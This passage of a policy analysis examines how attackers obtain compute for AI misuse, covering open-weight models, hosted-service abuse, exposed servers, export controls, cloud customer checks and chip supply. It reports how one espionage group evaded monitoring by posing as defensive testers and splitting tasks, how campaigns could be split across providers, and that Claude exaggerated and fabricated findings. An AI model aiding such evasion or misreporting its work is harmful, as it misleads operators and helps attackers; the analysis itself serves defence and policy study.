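| October disclosures | Critical flaws published | Unclear | Unclear |
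| Suspected theft at Binance | Possible attack | Possibly billions of dollars | Unclear |
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government | Attack on a real target | Extent unclear | The attackers used open-source AI agents |

The Taiwanese case is the most direct evidence of use by attackers. Axios reports that researchers at Dream, a security company, described it in the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The attackers therefore can't have used a downloaded copy of that model, but they evidently ran AI agents without one. An open-source agent is software that passes commands between a model and a computer, and it can work with an open or a closed model.

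Open models also help defenders, which makes the overall effect harder to measure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Suppose that open models triple the number of serious flaws people find but also speed up repairs, so that the share attackers exploit halves. The number of exploited flaws would then rise by 50 per cent, instead of tripling as it would if repairs got no faster.

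The dispute was still unresolved in November. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports from a conference in Lisbon on a claim by Anthropic's Guillaume Princen that open-weight models carry more risk "by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that both open and closed models have weaknesses, and that people can find and fix those of an open model because they are visible. Neither argument depends on how many attacks had taken place. Investigators would provide better evidence by recording which model an attacker used and whether it ran on a hosted service or a private server, and by comparing the number of successful break-ins before and after the weights came out.

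## Whether attackers can use hardware they do not own

An attacker who owns no chips can still run a frontier model by renting a server, paying a company that already hosts the model, misusing an account at the developer, or taking over someone else's machine. A hardware limit prevents an attack only if none of these routes supplies enough compute for it.

### Renting chips or buying tokens

Tom's Hardware quoted a price of $3.79 an hour to rent an H200. At that rate, the sixteen chips that run Kimi K2 with long texts cost about $61 an hour, or $10,200 a week. The cloud company generally doesn't see what the model writes, but it knows who pays the bill, or at least the name the customer gave.

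Criminals already use ordinary cloud computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator, apparently connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters, who ran ten Amazon cloud machines to collect login credentials. There seems to be no public count of criminals who rent AI chips to run their own models.

An attacker who uses a company that hosts open-weight models doesn't have to set up a server or pay for it while it sits idle. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated attacks with open models cost $46 or less per run. The host can close an abusive account, but anyone with enough chips can host the same weights, so a banned customer can try another company, perhaps in a different country.

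The market for such models is large. The leading Chinese models have open weights. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. This figure covers all kinds of use, so it shows how easily a customer can find a host but does not measure how many customers are malicious.

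### An espionage campaign that used Claude

The best-documented case of account abuse involved attackers who could probably have afforded their own hardware. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

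Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its claims.

Anthropic reports several operations a second at the peak, which allows a rough estimate of the hardware. If there were three operations a second and each agent acted every 80 seconds (the average estimated earlier for Anthropic's own agents), about 240 agents were working at once. They would need 30 chips at eight agents per chip, or about 2,700 if each agent used as much hardware as in Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration. The attackers didn't have to find these chips, because the developer supplied them along with the model.

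A state could presumably get 30 chips, but it couldn't have run Claude on them because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. Restricting the group's supply of hardware would therefore have made no difference to this campaign.

The hosted service also exposed the attackers to Anthropic's monitoring. They had presented their work as defensive security testing and split it into tasks that each looked legitimate, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

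Account abuse is common. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, an average of 16 a week. The count excludes cases with too little detail to study, abusers Anthropic didn't catch, and accounts with other developers.

Some attackers use other people's accounts. During the ShinyHunters break-ins, the operators stole keys that let software use a paid AI service. According to Anthropic, an attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Such an attacker does not need to own chips or pay for tokens, but is still limited by which requests the model refuses and how soon someone notices the misuse.

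That limit appears to be tighter for the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and all the cyber cases it described involved weaker models. Anthropic credits the extra safeguards on the stronger models, although few people had access to Mythos anyway.

### Exposed machines

Many people run small models at home or at work with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Some owners change this setting, which may let strangers on the internet use their models. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes how the security company and Censys, which scans the internet, searched for such machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in January.

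Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 machines in 130 countries, a little over 30 per cent of them in China. They saw 36 per cent of the machines only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. On nearly half of the machines, the model could use tools, meaning it could run code or operate other software as well as write text.

An attacker who uses one of these machines pays nothing, because the owner pays for the electricity, and no company monitors the requests. But few of the machines are likely to have enough memory for a frontier model. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most used four-bit compression. At four bits, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 gigabytes, while Mistral's Large 4 takes up 610.

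A large model spread across many small machines would run very slowly. Suppose 76 machines with 8 gigabytes each hold Large 4 between them, and passing the work from one to the next takes 50 milliseconds. Each token then takes 3.8 seconds, which gives about 23,000 tokens a day. A single stream on a proper server produces about 4.3 million. The machines could work on several requests at once, but no request would finish sooner.

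But small models are enough for many common campaigns, and the machines could supply a lot of compute for those. SentinelOne identified a group of 5,000 capable machines that were online 87 per cent of the time on average. If each generates 20 tokens a second, an attacker who could use 1 per cent of them would get about 75 million tokens a day. The largest disinformation campaign in Puri's simulation needs 10 million tokens in total.

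The study counted exposed machines, not attacks on them, so these figures measure the opportunity for misuse. Some exposed machines are useless to a stranger. In a separate count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 exposed machines, of which only about 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts.

Hijacked servers with data-centre chips would be far more valuable to an attacker, but there seems to be no comparable count of them. Their owners have more reason to notice the theft, because an hour on eight H200s is worth about $30.

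### What export controls restrict

Governments have mostly tried to limit access to compute by controlling who can buy chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy for certain chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

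*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. At eight agents per chip, these could run about seven million agents, far more than most attackers need. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia said in November that it had halted its H200 shipments to China.

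Officials can also apply export controls to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare calls this the first use of American export controls on an AI model instead of the chips that train it. National Law Review reports that Fable came back on 1 July with more safeguards, but that only approved American institutions could use Mythos.

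Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights the day after the order. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Chips are one possible chokepoint. A chip shortage in one country can limit mass surveillance or a very large fleet of AI agents there, but it doesn't affect an attacker who lives where chips are freely available and hardly affects one who needs eight chips for a day. Companies that rent out computing are another possible chokepoint, because they can refuse a customer who already has a model's weights.

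### Smuggling and foreign clouds

How well a chip export ban works depends on how well it is enforced abroad. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Singapore is examining whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, and Malaysia is investigating whether companies re-exported chips from its territory.

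Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. By then the investigation had lasted roughly two years or more. Enforcement at that speed can still slow a state that is building up hundreds of thousands of chips, but not someone who needs a server for a week. One case isn't enough to estimate how many chips smugglers move in total.

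Chinese companies had a simpler option, which was to rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the controls on China tightened. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them in those countries. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited this since 2023.

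Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the restriction also covers chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

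The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so the threshold in H200s is:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

Renting 758 of these chips would cost about $2 million a month. A customer with sixteen chips reaches only 2 per cent of the threshold. The rule can therefore hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a large model or run thousands of agents, but a small espionage team could stay far below the threshold. The rule also doesn't apply to criminals in countries that aren't on the list.

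The rule may face legal challenges. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, which may make sellers more careful even before it becomes law. Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) relays a CNBC report, which Reuters couldn't confirm, that Nvidia had warned its customers about the bill.

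### What a cloud company can check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out compute act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. These companies would secure their infrastructure, record how much compute each customer uses, verify who their customers are and what kind of work they run, and cut off those who break the rules.

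A provider already has billing records and basic technical data about its hardware, which it could probably use to tell training from inference and to measure how much compute a job uses. It can't currently verify finer details, such as which data a customer trains on, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues think "confidential computing" might one day let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

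The four roles would work differently against an attacker who rents sixteen chips. Identity checks could deter someone unwilling to give a real name, and the records could help investigators afterwards. But a provider that knows only that a customer is running inference has no reason to cut the customer off.

Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for frontier developers running workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Renting sixteen chips for a week costs about $10,000. Heim and colleagues kept the scope narrow partly to limit the burden on ordinary customers, and extending the checks to small renters would add to that burden.

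Under an executive order by President Biden, the United States was then preparing to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule brings back customer checks as a condition of selling chips. A supplier has to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of these checks.

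These checks cover the customer's nationality and ownership, not signs of crime. The Cloud Security Act, proposed in June 2026, comes closer to dealing with misuse. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), although its sponsors present it mainly as a measure against China.

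### Small jobs and long campaigns

The usual objection to such monitoring is that a small malicious job looks like an ordinary one. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers who each rent one server, and ten of them are criminals. An automated check that flags 90 per cent of the criminals and 1 per cent of the honest customers will flag nine criminals and about 100 honest customers, so more than nine out of ten alarms are false. The company can cut off everyone it flags and lose a lot of good business, or it can investigate each case, which may mean asking to see customers' private work.

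Defenders of monitoring reply that a large campaign is harder to hide. If only 20 customers rent more than a thousand chips, the company can examine all of them by hand. The GTG-1002 case partly supports this reply, since each task looked innocent but the sustained activity exposed the group.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic could read the requests. A company that rents out bare servers may know only that a customer has run inference all month, as an honest company with a popular chatbot would. Both kinds of provider can see sustained use, but it is much stronger evidence of misuse when the provider can also see what the model is doing.

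Detection can also come too late. The stolen key in the ShinyHunters case worked for about three weeks. GLM-5.3-Flash needed eight hours to build a browser exploit, and three weeks is long enough for 63 such runs in a row. In another of the group's break-ins, the attackers went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. Closing an account after ten days or three weeks can stop a campaign from growing, but it doesn't reverse thefts that have already happened.

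An attacker could also split a large campaign among several providers. The earlier estimate for 10,000 agents was about 150 servers with eight chips each. Twenty providers would each host seven or eight servers, which is unremarkable for a business customer. Only someone who could compare records across companies would notice the campaign's full size. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs international adoption, because customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. Sharing records would also give governments or rival companies a detailed view of honest customers' work.

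### Limits built into the chip

Some proposals would build controls into the hardware, where they would still work after a chip changes hands. The simplest is a location check. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach provisions from this and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

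Location checks would help officials detect smuggling. If a server sold to a company in Malaysia turns up in China, they might learn of it within days instead of after a long investigation. But the checks would not flag a chip that stays in Malaysia while a customer in China uses it remotely, or one that an attacker rents in Virginia.

Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger mechanisms, including limits on how many chips can communicate at high speed and chips that stop working unless an authority renews their permission. A communication limit could hinder large training runs, which need many closely connected chips. Eight or sixteen chips are enough to run most open models, so the limit would have to be extremely low to affect inference, and it would then also affect many ordinary businesses.

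Renewable permission could disable a stolen or smuggled chip, but officials would first have to know that someone was misusing it. Anyone who gained control of the renewal system could also shut down a hospital's computers or a whole country's data centres. Neither mechanism can easily be added to the millions of chips already in use.

### The same controls against different attackers

How much a control achieves depends on what the attacker can do instead.

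| Control | Lone user | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Almost no effect, since a hosted model or a few rented chips are enough | Little effect on small jobs | Can limit very large fleets, apart from smuggled and domestic chips |
| Limits on renting abroad | No effect at this scale | Little effect below several hundred chips | Can limit large rentals, but small teams stay below the threshold |
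| Customer checks by cloud companies | Deter people who have no false identity | Add cost and risk, but stolen accounts avoid them | Front companies can often pass them |
| Monitoring of hosted models | Strong against repeated misuse, weak against a few innocent-looking questions | Can end a campaign, sometimes after the damage | Can end a campaign, but the state can switch to an open model on its own chips |
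| Location checks in chips | No effect | Help against stolen chips | Make smuggling harder to hide |

Hardware controls are least effective against lone users, because they need so little hardware. Monitoring hosted models can still catch these users, and it is most valuable while closed models are clearly better than open ones. Once an open model is capable enough for their purpose, they can move to a less careful host or a private server.

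Customer checks hinder criminal groups more. These groups often want to run for weeks and attack many victims, which gives a provider time to notice them. A false identity or a stolen account gets around the check, but it costs money and may fail partway through an operation. If providers cut a group off after every ten days of work and it needs two days to set up again, it loses a sixth of its working time. It would then attack fewer victims, but it could still attack any particular target.

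Whether a state can use hardware it does not own depends on the size of the operation. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations, and on the lower estimate it needed no more chips than a medium-sized company might rent. Export controls could hardly have prevented an operation that small even if the group had used an open model. A state that wanted a model to read the messages of 50 million people would need thousands of chips for as long as the surveillance continued, and it would have trouble hiding that much use on foreign hardware.

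## How fast the supply of AI hardware can grow

Export controls and customer checks affect who can use AI chips, but the world's supply of chips limits everyone. Attackers, defenders and ordinary customers share that supply, and manufacturers can add only a limited number of chips each year. This limit hardly affects someone who needs eight chips for a day, but someone who wants 100,000 has to build a data centre or persuade an owner to give one up.

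### From the chip factory to the grid

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors, and a few other companies make the memory. A step called advanced packaging joins the two, and the finished chips then need a data centre with enough electricity.

Supply grew quickly at first because manufacturers could convert factories they already had. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that they were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and that a chip factory can easily switch to a new design. Memory makers have also moved production from ordinary computer memory to HBM. After these conversions, manufacturers have to build new factories to increase supply further.

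Suppliers are cautious about building new factories. In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim said that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and couldn't keep it 80 per cent busy. Makers of gas turbines for power stations, whose industry had been flat for a decade, are just as wary of sudden large orders. Memory makers want to expand but lack clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chip-making machines operate.

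Memory has the longest published lead time. Chey Tae-won, whose SK Group controls the memory maker SK Hynix, said in early 2026 that the industry's supply of wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) trailed demand by more than 20 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* reports his estimate that adding wafers takes at least four to five years, which presumably includes both constructing the factory and equipping it. SK Hynix's plans fit this estimate. It broke ground on a plant in Indiana in August 2026 and expects the state to be a key American source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

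| Stage | Lead time or state of supply | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| New memory wafers, including the factory and its machines | At least four to five years | Tom's Hardware |
| A plant to package and test memory | Under two years, for SK Hynix's plant at Cheongju | Tom's Hardware |
| Processors | Capacity "remains tight" at TSMC, which is spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 | CEPA, an American policy institute |
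| A very large data centre | About two years | Dünya's *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor* |
| Connection to the American grid | "Years" | CEPA |
| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to three months | Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) |

Analysts disagree about which stage of the supply chain is tightest in late 2026. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The company benefits when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, but about 80 per cent of its latest quarterly revenue was operating profit, which suggests that buyers are bidding hard for memory.

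Memory is probably the main bottleneck for the world as a whole, while electricity may be the bigger obstacle for a company opening a large new site in the United States. Heffernan (2026), in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, a commentary for investors, argues that the main bottleneck has shifted from memory to electricity, transformers and grid connections. If that were true everywhere, finished chips would be piling up in warehouses. But according to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered chips to work in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one company and buyers probably time their orders so that chips arrive when their buildings are ready.

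### The growth of the total stock

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers worldwide had sold AI chips with the combined peak speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times the total a year earlier. If buyers took three months to install new chips, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in use at that point.

Growth has since slowed a little. Jason Li of Epoch AI reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the combined peak speed of all chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The average since 2022 had been 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's January 2026 estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) found that the computing capacity sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch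 AI reports that it grew about sixfold in 2023. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the 20 million of late 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026 and 135 million by the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which is older, projected 100 million by the end of 2027. In that forecast, making more chips accounts for growth of about 1.65 times a year, and making better ones accounts for about 1.35 times.

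A lack of funding or political opposition could slow this growth before limits on factory capacity do. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). All except Microsoft now spend more than their operations bring in, so they depend on savings or outside capital. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres.

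The capacity to run agents grew faster than peak speed, by a factor of 4.6 over the same year. Li's estimate uses an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of text in progress. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips scores eight times as high as an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the work. The index gives a theoretical maximum, and a test with Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted rate. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because Nvidia's next generation improves on the GB300's score by a factor of only about 2.2.

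The total stock of chips limits how much AI work anyone can buy. At eight agents per chip, 16 million chips could run 128 million agents at once. If each agent needed about eleven chips, as in Anthropic's April demonstration, the limit would be about 1.4 million agents. In both cases, the chips could do no other work.

### Whose supply is growing

The world's supply of AI hardware grows mostly because companies spend more every year, and an attacker with a fixed budget doesn't share in that part of the growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. In 2026, however, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent by May.

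The formula $t = \ln S / (\ln g + \ln e)$ shows how much this changes the wait. The table assumes that an actor has a hundredth of the compute a task needs ($S = 100$) and that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year ($e = 3$).

| How the actor's supply changes | Annual factor $g$ | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a constant share of the world's capacity for running agents | 4.6 | 1.8 years |
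| Keeps a constant share of the world's peak computing speed | 2.6 | 2.2 years |
| Has a fixed budget while chips improve at their historical rate | 1.3 | 3.4 years |
| Has a fixed budget while rents rise 30 per cent every year | 0.77 | 5.5 years |

A long shortage would therefore make an attacker with a fixed budget wait about two years longer than they would if chips improved at the normal pace. A single year of higher rental prices would add much less delay. The industry's overall growth is a much better guide to the prospects of a large company or a state than to those of a criminal with savings.

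### The shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American reports that Anthropic told subscribers their allowance would run down faster at busy times, and that the company stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million.

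Heim told the magazine that demand can rise so suddenly because the number of users and the amount each one uses can grow together. If both grow tenfold, the companies need close to a hundred times the compute. He expected supply to stay somewhat short until companies raised their prices. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) also found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

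Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. He attributes the shortage in early 2026 to software development alone, and expects a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending to add supply. SK Hynix's forecast makes a quick end less likely, since the new data centres will need memory too. But Evans also notes that models are becoming much more efficient, and a forecast of memory production doesn't cover how much work companies will get out of each chip.

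### Eight chips and 100,000

According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Dünya puts the largest known site at about 1.1 million. An actor who wants 100,000 chips today therefore needs about a tenth of the largest site's capacity. The table compares that actor with one who wants eight chips, using the H200 rental price of $3.79 an hour quoted by Tom's Hardware.

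| | Eight chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a day | $728 | $9.1 million |
| Rent for a year | $266,000 | $3.3 billion |
| Share of the 16 million in use at the end of 2025 | 0.00005% | 0.6% |
| Likely wait | Hours or days, if a cloud company has a server free | Months to take over an existing site, about two years or more to build one |

The larger actor may also pay more per chip. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. That is at most $50,000 per chip per year, or $5.70 an hour, and somewhat less if the second site's chips are counted. At $5.70 an hour, 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion a year. Even at $3.79 an hour, RAND's most capable attacker, with a budget of $1 billion, could rent that many chips for only 110 days.

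Few owners have 100,000 chips to spare, and those that do would want to know who was renting them. An actor who wanted to avoid that scrutiny would have to build a site. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 112 megawatts, roughly what 88,000 American homes use. The actor would have to apply for a grid connection or buy generators, and compete for memory that other customers have already reserved.

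An actor who wants only eight chips avoids these supply limits. If every cloud company were full, they could outbid another small customer, use a hosted open-weight model or wait a few days. The shortage does raise the price of a home computer with enough memory for a large model, but the actor could rent a server instead. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that computer memory and solid-state drives together would cost 130 per cent more by the end of 2026.

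### Attackers and defenders in a shortage

High prices stop some offenders. Someone who would try AI-assisted fraud at $20 a month may not bother at $200, and a group that needs thousands of agents has to earn more from each victim. But a thief using a stolen key doesn't pay for the tokens, so a higher price only makes the key more valuable. Usage limits are more of an obstacle to thieves because they also apply to stolen subscriptions. An owner who keeps hitting the limit may also realize sooner that someone else is using the account.

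Defenders often need more compute than attackers because they have to check everything. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the Firefox exploits GLM-5.3 built for Epoch AI cost about $1,000 each. Suppose defenders can check a program for the same price and have 10,000 programs to protect. A budget of $10 million would just cover them all. If prices rose by 30 per cent, the same budget would cover about 7,700 and leave about 2,300 unchecked.

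An attacker who doesn't know which programs the defenders missed would have to try four or five on average before reaching one, which would cost about $5,600 at the higher price. This assumes that every unchecked program has a flaw and that the attacker finds it on the first attempt. The price rise has made the attacker's work slightly more expensive and created thousands of openings.

This calculation exaggerates the defenders' problem by treating them as a single buyer. A software company only has to check its own products, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. It might pay $1,300 to protect a million people. A hospital that buys its software mainly needs to install repairs promptly, which takes very little AI. The shortage is worst for defenders whose software nobody else looks after, such as volunteers who maintain a free program or a city with its own old systems.

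Leicht argues that defenders face a further disadvantage because they need the best model, while an attacker may manage with an older and cheaper one. When Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations, he writes, cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments found only American corporations on the list. Security concerns explain much of the selection, so extra chips alone would not have put everyone on the list. Leicht still wants far more data centres, and suggests that allied countries offer developers cheap energy in return for guaranteed access.

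Scarcity therefore seems to help defenders against large, untargeted campaigns, in which each attack must earn back the cost of its compute. It probably hurts them against an attacker who needs only one flaw, because compute at any likely price is a small expense for that attacker but not for the defenders.

### States and insiders with their own data centres

A shortage limits how fast someone can add chips, but they can still use the ones they have. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could run about 14 million agents at eight per chip, or about 150,000 if each agent needs eleven chips. An insider who diverted 1 per cent of them would have 17,000 chips without ordering any. Heim told Scientific American that companies reportedly use around 60 per cent of their compute for research and development. Misuse might be easier to hide there than in customer traffic, because the company's own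 staff start the jobs and the purpose of the jobs changes constantly.

Governments can also buy or commandeer capacity. Heffernan reports, citing the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System for strike missions against 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. During the same months, paying customers were running into usage limits. People will disagree about whether this military use is legitimate, and Heffernan doesn't say how much compute it took, but it shows that a government with contracts in place can use AI on a large scale while others can't get enough.

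China is the main example of a powerful state that is short of AI chips. An American official said in mid-2025 that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. According to CEPA, Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, though actual output may be lower.

Even if Huawei met the target and each chip equalled an H100, it would produce only 600,000 H100-equivalents that year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. That share of the 20 million in late 2025 is more than 12 million. Nvidia also leads in quality, and Elly Rostoum, in the CEPA article, says she thinks the gap between the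 Ascend line and Nvidia's Blackwell generation matters for training frontier models.

China's total supply is much larger than Huawei's output, because Chinese companies have imported chips for years. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States. China's share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is therefore about 2 million.

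That would be enough for some forms of mass surveillance. The earlier example, a model that reads the messages of 50 million people, would need about 350,000 chips if scaled up to China's 1.4 billion. That is less than a fifth of China's share, though Chinese companies could not use those chips for other work. The version with a hundred times as many tokens per person would need 35 million chips, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If China's tenth grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach that number in about three years. Models that need less computing power would make this surveillance possible sooner.

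Analysis of the compute gap between the United States and China mostly concerns its effect on training. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. This alone would put American models about 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers cut the lead to about six and a half months by training on the output of American models. China's main shortage is chips, because it is building power supplies for data centres quickly, while American companies have chips but struggle to connect them to power.

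Rostoum wants export controls to keep China short of compute. She thinks letting a country have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips is more like making an agreement on military bases than granting an ordinary export licence. That fits the surveillance figures, in which a few hundred thousand chips determine whether a state can read everyone's messages.

### Fewer holders with more chips each

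Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration reduces the number of actors who could attempt misuse on the largest scale, but increases what each of them could do.

Suppose that 20 million chips are split equally among 100 holders, and that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of abusing its chips in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent, and each abuser would have 200,000 chips. With five equal holders, the chance falls to 5 per cent, but each abuser would have 4 million chips. The expected number of chips in abusive hands is 200,000 in both cases.

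Whether concentration makes the world safer depends on how harm grows with the number of chips. Let $C$ be the total number of chips, $N$ the number of equal holders and $q$ the chance that each abuses its share, and suppose that the harm from $c$ chips is proportional to $c^{\alpha}$. The expected harm is then proportional to:

$$N q \left(\frac{C}{N}\right)^{\alpha} = q\,C^{\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$$

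If $\alpha$ is less than one, each extra chip adds less harm than the one before, so concentrating chips among fewer holders reduces the expected total harm. Fraud may work like this, because fraudsters can target the easiest victims first. If $\alpha$ is greater than one, concentration increases the expected harm. Population-wide surveillance and attempts to seize power may be examples, since half the necessary chips may achieve much less than half the result.

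The chance $q$ may also change, because inspectors can watch five companies more closely than a hundred, but five very large companies may have more influence over their inspectors. Much also depends on whether the chips' user also owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a cloud company could cut off either developer if its insiders were misusing that compute. Google and Meta mostly own theirs, so only their own staff or a government can check how they use it.

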